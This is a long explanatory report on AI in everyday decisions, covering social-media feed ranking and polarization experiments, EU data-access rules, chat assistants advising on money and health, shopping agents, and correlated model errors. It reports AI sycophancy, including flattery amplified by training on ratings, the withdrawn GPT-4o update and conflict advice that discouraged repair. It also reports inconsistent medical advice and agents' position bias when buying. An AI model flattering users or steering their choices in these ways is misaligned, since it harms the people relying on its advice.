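Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to score each political post on eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party, and treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Moving these posts down in the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91%. People felt less angry and less sad while scrolling, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterward.

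The researchers equate the change in warmth with about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between US parties, which makes two degrees out of a hundred sound larger than it is. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. The opposite result in the group that saw more hostile posts makes chance a less likely explanation. The participants were fairly heavy users, with a median of 94 posts a day. Social Media Today put the average X user at 20 to 30 in January 2026, but didn't say who had measured it or how.

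Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. Their five rankings included one that promoted constructive posts and demoted insulting ones, and another that added posts from credible news sources. The pooled reduction in their main polarization index was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to the 51st percentile. They had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. Even if none of the rankings had an effect, testing ten outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive in roughly half of such studies, so the polarization result needs repeating. The estimates for all five rankings do point the same way, which supports the result.

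The new rankings only slightly changed how much time people spent on the platforms. Daily use per person fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. This is evidence against the idea that a platform must always lose business by ranking differently, though 22 seconds adds up over all of Facebook's users. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the group with added news and in a group that saw posts challenging political stereotypes. The added news didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news.

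Both extension studies probably miss some of what would happen if a platform made the change itself. Stray and colleagues couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Changing the ranking for everyone might also alter what people write, since politicians and journalists would learn which posts it favored. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effect. That seems plausible, but some people might instead learn to write hostile posts that the classifier doesn't detect.

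### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps every hostile post by the accounts a person follows. Piccardi and colleagues moved the hostile posts down wherever they came from. It is quite possible that switching off a ranking algorithm does little to reduce polarization while removing a particular kind of post does more.

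The algorithm's effect also depends on which feed people start with. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm off had no effect on political opinions, which agrees with the Meta result, but switching it on did. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

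Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this difference. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users started following those activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had been moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. So when someone who has used the algorithm for years switches it off, she still sees posts from accounts it led her to follow.

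Another possible explanation is that the 24% who had chosen the chronological feed respond differently to the same posts because they differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture, such as how much they like to control what they see. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

If the first explanation is right, finding no effect when an algorithm is switched off is only weak evidence that the algorithm is harmless. A platform could also fix its ranking without undoing the effects, so the lag would last until people's feeds had recovered too.

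Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in either direction, although opinions about current events shifted. Party loyalties are old and firm, but a person may not have a settled view of a new criminal case. The two studies in which polarization fell also measured it differently. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party. Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, and part of the narrowing they found came from people cooling toward their own.

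Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, users and ranking systems, so an effect on one may not appear on the other. Together, the experiments suggest that ranking can shift political attitudes, usually by a small amount for each person, and that the size of the shift depends heavily on what the platform changes.

### Why outside researchers need the platforms' data

A platform records which posts it considered, what it predicted, what it showed each user and what its own trials found. Outside researchers have almost none of this data, just as they lack chat assistants' conversation logs. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' self-reports that they had stayed on their assigned feed, and their sample was too small to compare groups of users reliably. A study run with the platform can be larger, but it depends on the company it is evaluating.

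Published code shows only part of how a recommendation system chooses what people see. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics said that Twitter's first code release, in 2023, left out key parameters, the trained model's weights and the data. According to an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute, data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Around the time of the release, Twitter also largely closed the data connection that outside researchers had used.

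X's August 2026 release goes further. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it includes the parameters that weigh the different signals, and that outside specialists reviewed the code before its release. X withheld the systems that use Grok, an AI model, to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that publishing them would help spammers. Outsiders can now study how the formula weighs one action against another, but they still need data on real users to find out which posts this favors, and for whom.

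Unlike banks with their frozen credit models, platforms can also change their ranking at any time, even during an experiment, without telling the researchers. Gauthier and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2023 and published in February 2026. By then, according to its owner, Elon Musk, X had been running a "purely AI" version of the feed since the previous November. The published study doesn't show whether the conservative tilt survived that change.

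### The EU's data-access rule

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to data that very large online platforms and search engines would otherwise keep private. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU. RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, a law firm's summary, gives illegal content, health misinformation, and harm to minors or democracy as examples of these risks.

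A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises online services in each member state. She can apply in her own country or in the one where the platform has its EU base, but the coordinator in the platform's country decides whether to request the data for her, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, adds that researchers must first consider whether publicly accessible data would be enough. They apply for public data directly to the platform, under a separate provision.

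The process for giving vetted researchers access to platform data has been slow to start. Member states had to appoint their coordinators by February 2024, but the detailed rules took effect only in autumn 2025. *EU's platform data-access system enters crucial test phase* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in February that regulators were beginning to assess the first wave of applications. In March, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described in *If at first you don't succeed* how their own application from that wave had failed. One rejection is weak evidence about the success rate, and early applicants to any new scheme will make mistakes that later ones avoid. But on 19 May, 27 months after the deadline for appointing coordinators, regulators were still meeting the platforms to help launch the first data requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*,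 2026).

Even a well-run system would meet only some of researchers' needs. The rule lets them request data but not change anyone's feed, so they would still need the platform's cooperation or a browser extension to run an experiment. The experiments described above also mostly concern US users and US politics, and a similar study would qualify only if it addressed a risk in the EU. The rule would probably be most useful for getting records of what platforms showed people on their phones, which the extensions can't collect.

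## How chat assistants came to advise on money, health and purchases

Chat assistants are trained partly on people's ratings of their answers, whereas recommendation feeds are trained on clicks. A rater can decide in a minute whether an answer about a pension reads well, but it may take thirty years to find out whether the advice was good.

### From predicting text to giving advice

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The model learns a lot about subjects such as mortgages and migraines this way, but it might follow the question "Should I fix my mortgage rate?" with more questions, as in a list of frequently asked questions, instead of answering it. The developer therefore trains it further on sample conversations that contain helpful answers.

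The next stage uses ratings. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard method, the scores are meant to satisfy

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is the same curve that turns a credit score into a probability of default. The developer then adjusts the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from its earlier version. Without the penalty, the assistant tends to produce strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

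Agreeable answers get higher ratings when raters like them and can't tell that the advice is poor. Suppose a man writes that he is excited about putting his savings into a friend's restaurant. Answer A praises the plan, and answer B points out that he will need the money next year. Of 100 raters, 30 know enough about finance to pick B on its merits. The other 70 go by how the answers read, and 55 of them pick A. Answer A wins 55 to 45, so its score is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

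Training can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency. Training that fully optimizes the score multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of 7.4. An assistant that gave the two answers equally often before training would praise the restaurant plan 88% of the time after it.

The same arithmetic also amplifies good judgment. If 55 of the 100 raters had picked B, the assistant would have warned the man 88% of the time. So it matters a lot who the raters are and what they know. Developers can also train the assistant to follow written rules that discourage flattery, or train it on problems with checkable answers, but whether to invest in a friend's restaurant isn't one of those problems.

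Training on approval is therefore one plausible source of sycophancy. Developers know about the problem, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was too flattering. But they still need some way to judge answers, and approval is easy to collect.

### How many people ask, and what they ask for

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion as of September. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported more than 900 million for ChatGPT. These are the company's own counts, and they include people who did not ask for advice on money, health or purchases.

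Advice may be a modest share of chat assistant use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million interactions with its Claude assistant, software development and similar technical work accounted for about 40%. ChatGPT's users probably do less programming, so advice could be a larger share of their use.

The figures on personal finance are better. The polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. About two-thirds used AI for some purpose. About 15% used it to help with personal finance tasks, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension, which is 16% of the 92% who did at least one such task.

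Use was higher for harder decisions. Around a third of people who had recently shopped for pensions or investments used AI, as did nearly half of the small group who had sought debt advice. The pension figure made headlines, but Marchant (2026), in *FCA: One third of consumers using AI for pension advice*, reports that it came from about 5% of respondents. That is roughly 250 people, about 80 of whom used AI.

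People can use an assistant to help with their money in three ways. Someone who asks how much she can put into a tax-free savings account this year is looking up a fact, which she can check on a government website. Someone who asks whether to pay off her credit card or build up savings wants advice, and a good answer depends on details of her situation that the assistant may not know. Someone who tells an agent to move her spare cash each month to wherever it earns the most has handed over the decision.

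Among people who used AI for personal finance tasks, 72% had it summarize or explain information and 61% had it suggest what to do. About a quarter had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements, and 14% had given an AI tool ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. A tool could make few decisions for a user without such access, though having access doesn't mean that it makes them.

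Most people who use AI while shopping say they check its advice. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% said they compared the advice with other sources, and between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion. Some may have done both, since the percentages add up to more than 100. These figures are fairly reassuring, though they rely on people's memory of how carefully they checked.

The survey also described hypothetical services with increasing autonomy. If the AI only made recommendations, 36% would probably or definitely use it. This fell to 30% if the AI could act with permission each time, and to 20% if it acted alone within goals the customer had set. The FCA equates the last figure with 11 million adults. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the FCA's board on the future of AI in retail finance, takes it as a sign that demand for delegation is already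 emerging.

However, 68% said they would not use the autonomous version. All respondents saw the three versions in the same order, so the most autonomous one may have looked riskier next to the two before it. The product was also imaginary, so the answers are weak evidence for or against real demand.

Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. For most of the rest, the alternative to a chat assistant is a search engine, a relative or a guess. An assistant that is worse than a good adviser could still leave many of them better off.

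### What happened when the public asked medical questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues made this kind of comparison for health in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

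The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
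| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models. Those who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

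The correct information was lost in two stages. Some of it never came up, often because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more details in only seven of these. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

The rest came up but didn't reach the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in the end, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in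 a dark room.

The usual laboratory tests would have missed most of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while participants using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results on particular scenarios predicted the human results weakly or not at all. A developer can run either test overnight, but recruiting 1,298 people takes months.

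Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the journal received the paper in May 2025 and published it in 2026. By then the companies had replaced all three models with newer ones, and this delay is a serious obstacle to keeping pace. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users will benefit. An assistant that asks more questions before answering might well solve the problem of users leaving out symptoms, but they would still have trouble choosing if it gave them a mixed list of suggestions.

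The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out written cases, and someone with a real headache might try harder. But this applies to the control group too, so it doesn't obviously explain why the models failed to help.

The same difficulty probably affects advice about money. A man who asks whether to pay extra off his mortgage may not mention that he owes £4,000 on a credit card at 25% interest, because he doesn't know it matters. A human adviser would ask about his debts first. If the assistant doesn't, it can give a sensible answer to his question and still leave him worse off.

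### Advice that flatters and advice that persuades

The medical trial examined whether people got the right information. Sycophancy can do harm even when every fact in the answer is correct, because it affects how people judge their own conduct.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who received advice about personal conflicts from a sycophantic model with people who received it from one that didn't flatter them. The first group was significantly less willing to repair the conflict, probably because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view.

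Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to return to it. This is the same pattern as in the restaurant example, but observed in real people. A developer that trains on such ratings will strengthen the behavior that damaged people's judgment, while its satisfaction and repeat-use figures improve.

The researchers measured what people intended to do, which is easier to change than what they do, and findings about quarrels with friends may not apply to financial decisions. Companies have released many models since 2025, and some may flatter users less. But the participants preferred flattery, and a new model won't change that preference. As long as developers train models on users' approval, each new version will need to be tested again.

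An assistant can also change a person's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions they would argue, and the researchers paid them to prepare for an average of eight hours. The debaters shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group. The AI shifted them by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

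The debaters had chosen what to argue, which makes the AI's lead more impressive. But the conversations took place in text, and a language model can produce dense factual argument faster than anyone can type. Earlier research had shown that this kind of argument is particularly good at changing views on policy. The gap might be smaller face to face, and attitudes to a policy may be easier to shift than a decision about one's own savings.

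Persuasion and sycophancy have opposite effects, since a sycophantic assistant tells the man with the restaurant plan what he already believes, while a persuasive one might talk him out of it. Persuasiveness is useful when the adviser is right, but it makes errors more harmful and gives anyone who can influence the assistant's recommendations a strong reason to do so.

Researchers need chat logs to find out how often real conversations go badly wrong. *Who's in Charge?* used an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of Claude interactions from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It looked for signs that a conversation could weaken the user's own judgment, for instance by seriously distorting their picture of reality. It estimated that about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for such distortion, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with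 100 million daily conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

The potential for harm varied by subject and was minimal in technical work such as programming. Cases where harm seemed to have occurred were rarer than cases with the potential for it. The analysis covers only what people typed, so it can't establish what they did afterwards.

Rates this low make ordinary testing unreliable. A tester who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 47% chance of seeing no cases of severe distortion, and would need to read about 3,900 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. Outside researchers generally couldn't do this analysis, though Anthropic could repeat it for each new model.

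### From recommending a product to buying it

At first, a chat assistant could recommend a kettle, but the user had to buy it. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which can do much of the buying too. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot runs continuously, browses websites on its own remote computer and, with permission, signs in to the user's accounts. It can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which is currently available only to subscribers on two US plans, and the user confirms every payment.

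In December OpenAI extended dots, its AI agents, to its $20-a-month plan. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes the company's claim that a dot is now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but still checks before important actions. Fewer interruptions make the product more pleasant to use but give the user fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Mills describes how two US investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, already let customers connect their own agents to trade according to criteria the customer sets. In research by PYMNTS, 62% of US consumers expected to use agents for shopping at least occasionally within two years, although PYMNTS's chief executive thinks this is mostly browsing and that few people are ready to let an agent choose and pay.

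An agent's choices can depend on things that shouldn't matter to the buyer. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this with a simulated shop in which the researchers controlled everything the agent saw. They shuffled the products' positions, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "sponsored" or a warning of low stock. Because they made these changes at random, any consistent difference in what an agent bought must have come from the changes.

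A product's position on the page alone had a very large effect on whether the agents chose it, and different models favored different positions. The researchers conclude that people who delegate purchases may sometimes pay more or get lower-rated products. However, they gave the agents a generic instruction, and a more specific one, such as to buy the cheapest kettle with at least four stars, leaves less room for error.

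If an agent's position bias leads it to choose a £34 kettle over an identical £30 one in a quarter of orders, customers lose an average of £1 per order, or £10 million over ten million orders. The average customer has little reason to notice or complain. The confirmation screen doesn't help much, because users approve the £34 kettle there and may not see the £30 one.

A model update can also change the bias, so test results for a shopping agent can become outdated in a way that results for a frozen credit model do not. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference for products in the bottom row became a preference for the top row. If a consumer group had tested the preview and warned its members about the bottom row, its advice would have been wrong after the release. The models in these experiments date from 2025, so the results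 are better evidence that such biases occur than of what a dot would buy today.

Sellers have a reason to learn these biases, and the researchers found that sellers can strategically target AI buyers. The assistant's developer may also have divided interests. OpenAI reported that its advertising pilot in ChatGPT reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. Advertising doesn't necessarily distort the advice, and a company that lost users' trust would lose money. But a user who sees only the recommendation can't easily tell whether advertising has distorted it.

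### Who pays for a mistake

A lender loses money when its credit model underestimates a borrower's risk, so it has good reason to find out why. The developer of a chat assistant has less reason to investigate when the assistant recommends the wrong insurance policy, because the user bears the loss and the developer still collects the subscription fee. The developer may never learn about the error, particularly if the user discovers it only when she makes a claim two years later.

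If a regulated UK firm gives bad advice, the customer can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles such disputes. Neither route applies to investment advice from a general-purpose assistant, which is outside the remit of the financial regulator, the FCA. Only 40% of respondents to the FCA's survey knew this. Among those who already used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed that at least one of the routes was open to them, compared with 21% of all respondents.

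Mills classifies about a quarter of adults as less aware of AI's limitations, including 7% who also lack confidence in using it and may rely on it too heavily. Mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* reports that financial advisers had already warned that AI tools may be giving unregulated advice without consequences for the companies that run them.

Responsibility is harder to assign once an agent acts on a user's behalf. With ordinary advice, the user made the final decision and could have checked the advice first. If she approves a payment after seeing only the agent's choice, the developer can still argue that she decided. If the agent acts alone within rules she set months ago, she never approved that particular action. The fault might lie in her instructions, the model, a misleading product page or the bank's connection to the agent. A submission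 by the UK consumer charity Citizens Advice, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, finds that it is unclear who is liable for agents' decisions.

One of the hypothetical services in the FCA's survey would decide by itself when to switch a customer's bank account and then move her regular payments across. If it missed one, she could fall behind on a loan without knowing it. Even if the bank refunded its late fee, the missed payment might stay on her credit report, where it would count against her in the next lender's model.

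## Why wide use makes safety work more urgent, and the case against

One missed loan payment is a small harm, which the customer and her bank can usually sort out. If the fault that caused it is in a product with a billion users, a great many people may miss payments before anyone repairs it. This is the argument from scale, and it amounts to a multiplication:

expected people harmed = people exposed each week × weekly chance of harm × weeks until a fix

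Suppose a chat assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly OpenAI's current figure, and gives seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000 each week. That is 12,000 people a week. If the developer takes four weeks to release a fix, the fault harms 48,000 people. If it takes eight weeks, the fault harms 96,000. A rival assistant with the same fault and 50,000 users would harm one person every two weeks.

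The formula assumes that harm is random. If the fault affects only people with a rare illness, the same users may get bad advice week after week, so fewer people are harmed, each more severely.

Wide use also helps developers find faults. Suppose one harmed user in 1,000 complains, and the developer investigates after 12 complaints. About 12,000 people will be harmed before the investigation starts, whatever the size of the service. The large service would reach that number in a week, and the small one in about 460 years. But the harm done during the repair grows with the number of users. If the repair takes four weeks, the fault will harm another 48,000 people at the large service and two at the small one.

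The count leaves out how bad each harm is and whether anyone can undo it. If 12,000 people each pay £4 too much for a kettle, the company can refund the £48,000. If an assistant tells 12 people with a brain hemorrhage to lie down, some of them may die. A quick fix with compensation can make up for weak testing when the harm is reversible. Testing before release matters much more when the harm is irreversible, because a later fix protects only future users.

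### When many firms use one model

The formula also treats each decision separately, which understates the harm when several firms make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants. All three would refuse one reliable applicant in 1,000 if their errors were unrelated, but one in ten if they used the same model. An auditor who checked each lender separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

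In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. The ratio is 1 for the unrelated lenders and 100 for the lenders with a shared model. The researchers trained pairs of models to predict two things about each of 1,000 German credit contracts. Training both models on the same records generally raised the ratio, although the error rates hardly changed. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models with a shared base, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

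Buying models from different developers may not do much to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models score resumes against job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of them were rejected in error. But in separate tests on questions with known answers, the models often gave the same wrong answer, and the more accurate models did so more often.

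A change that developers make to improve each model can also lead all the models to reject the same people. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their skills and experience. It also raised the share of applicants rejected by every model from 5.6% to 17.3%, and made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older people. These were fairly small models that run on a single chip, so the figures may differ for the largest commercial ones. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found a similar pattern in systems already in use, where improving the models mostly didn't reduce shared failures.

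Firms can also lose by sharing an algorithm, even one that is more accurate than their own staff. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns to hire one person each. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with the more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own staff would give it an independent ranking, which might pick out a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

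Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that using the same hiring algorithm can leave two firms worse off. Their proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second, and that a firm does better when its competitor ranks less accurately. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, although together they would hire better people without it. The problem disappears if the algorithm is nearly perfect, because the firms then hire the two best candidates.

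Researchers disagree about how much this matters for society as a whole. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a different model of a hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues with 30 vacancies and 60 applicants, successful applicants got jobs they liked more, on average, when every firm used the same model, because the favored applicants had more offers to choose from. But that average leaves out everyone who got no job. A limit on the total loss also doesn't limit the loss to a person whom every firm rejects, since another applicant's gain may offset hers in the total.

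Lending differs from hiring because a lender can approve everyone who qualifies. If all lenders wrongly refuse the same reliable payer, nobody else gets a loan in her place. Lenders using different models can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same credit report with little history. In UK finance, members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), an advisory group, have identified reliance on a few AI vendors as another possible source of correlated risk. To find these failures, researchers have to compare several firms' decisions about the same people, and a single firm doesn't have that data.

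### Why faults become harder to repair

A lender that bought a scoring model last month can go back to manual review fairly easily, but it has little evidence yet that anything is wrong. After five years it may have no underwriters left, and its customers will expect an answer in seconds. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British academic David Collingridge. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it does, it is difficult to change. *Radical Optionality* describes a similar choice for governments, which may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they regulate AI early, but may lose the chance to regulate it effectively if they wait.

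Software is often easy to change, but the habits and organizations built around it are not. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because users could go back to the previous version. Removing chat assistants from schools would be much harder. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that it may be impossible even after it becomes clear that the assistants harm learning. A lender can stay able to stop using AI by keeping some staff who can assess loans by hand, but it pays their salaries every year and may never need them.

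### A model of adopting while learning

Acemoglu and Lensman built an economic model of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its productivity, and some can't switch back.

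In their main case, the damage is at least as large as the sector's output. If the new technology is equally suited to every sector, a sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. On the right, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is still to come, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss if the sector is stuck with the new technology, which is the old output it gives up plus the damage in excess of its new output. The damage is *δ* times the new output. Society's discount rate is *ρ*.

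Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so *μ* falls even if nobody adopts the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the affected sectors would be stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and the two technologies start equally productive. Putting these values into the condition gives the following path.

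| Year | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly because switching gains little while the two technologies are about equally productive, and the risk is highest then. The sectors with the least potential damage switch first. From about the third decade, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its productivity.

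The 40 to 60 years depend on assumptions and are not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they assumed the range of damage. The order of adoption is more useful than the dates. Firms left to themselves adopt AI too quickly because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy.

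The case for waiting would weaken or reverse under different assumptions. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. Faster adoption could also be best if regulation or something else could prevent misuse. If damage were small compared with output, faster growth would be a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Many faults in everyday decisions probably cause relatively little damage. For example, a somewhat biased credit model does less damage than the value of all the lending it supports. However, Acemoglu and Lensman point out that even a small chance of large damage justifies a longer wait.

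Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many scenarios, tools that act after the harm, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions. For everyday decisions, this advantage depends on injured people knowing that they have been harmed and by whom, and a borrower wrongly refused a loan often knows neither.

Perhaps the most questionable assumption for everyday AI is that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors.

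### The case for deploying sooner

Many faults have shown up only in use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations that its developers evidently hadn't expected. They also describe a tool by the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

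The sepsis case is weaker evidence for learning from deployment than it first appears. Patients bore the harm from a mistake that a careful reviewer could have found before deployment by asking when each piece of data became available. The Bing case is better evidence, because it's hard to test for behavior that nobody has thought of.

However, learning from use rarely requires a billion users. If a fault harms one user in 100,000 each week, a developer needs about 300,000 people to use the product for a week to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The fault would harm about three of them, compared with 12,000 people after a full release. Someone still has to recognize the case, and a short trial will miss harms that build up over months. Some effects, such as every lender refusing the same person, appear only when use is wide. On the whole, though, the argument for learning from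 use favors a limited release with good monitoring over either a long delay or an immediate release to everyone.

Delay also withholds benefits, and the same multiplication applies to them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a feature has the fault. Four weeks of testing before release would be certain to reveal the fault if it is there, and a repair after release would also take four weeks. Releasing the feature now would harm 4,800 people on average. If the feature would also do one user in 100,000 some real good each week, a four-week delay would deprive 48,000 people of that benefit. The delay is worthwhile only if each harm is more than ten times as bad as each missed benefit.

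This is a serious objection to delaying low-risk products, but claims of benefit need evidence as much as claims of harm do. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public chose the right course of action no more often with a chat assistant than without one, even though the models did well when tested alone. A developer that assumed each correct answer in the laboratory meant one person helped would have greatly overestimated the harm of waiting.

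Supporters of faster deployment also point out that the human decisions AI replaces are biased. A large study cited by Bone and colleagues found that US employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones. A fair test of a model therefore compares it with the people it would replace. If the model is less biased, delaying its use until it is perfect would leave applicants worse off.

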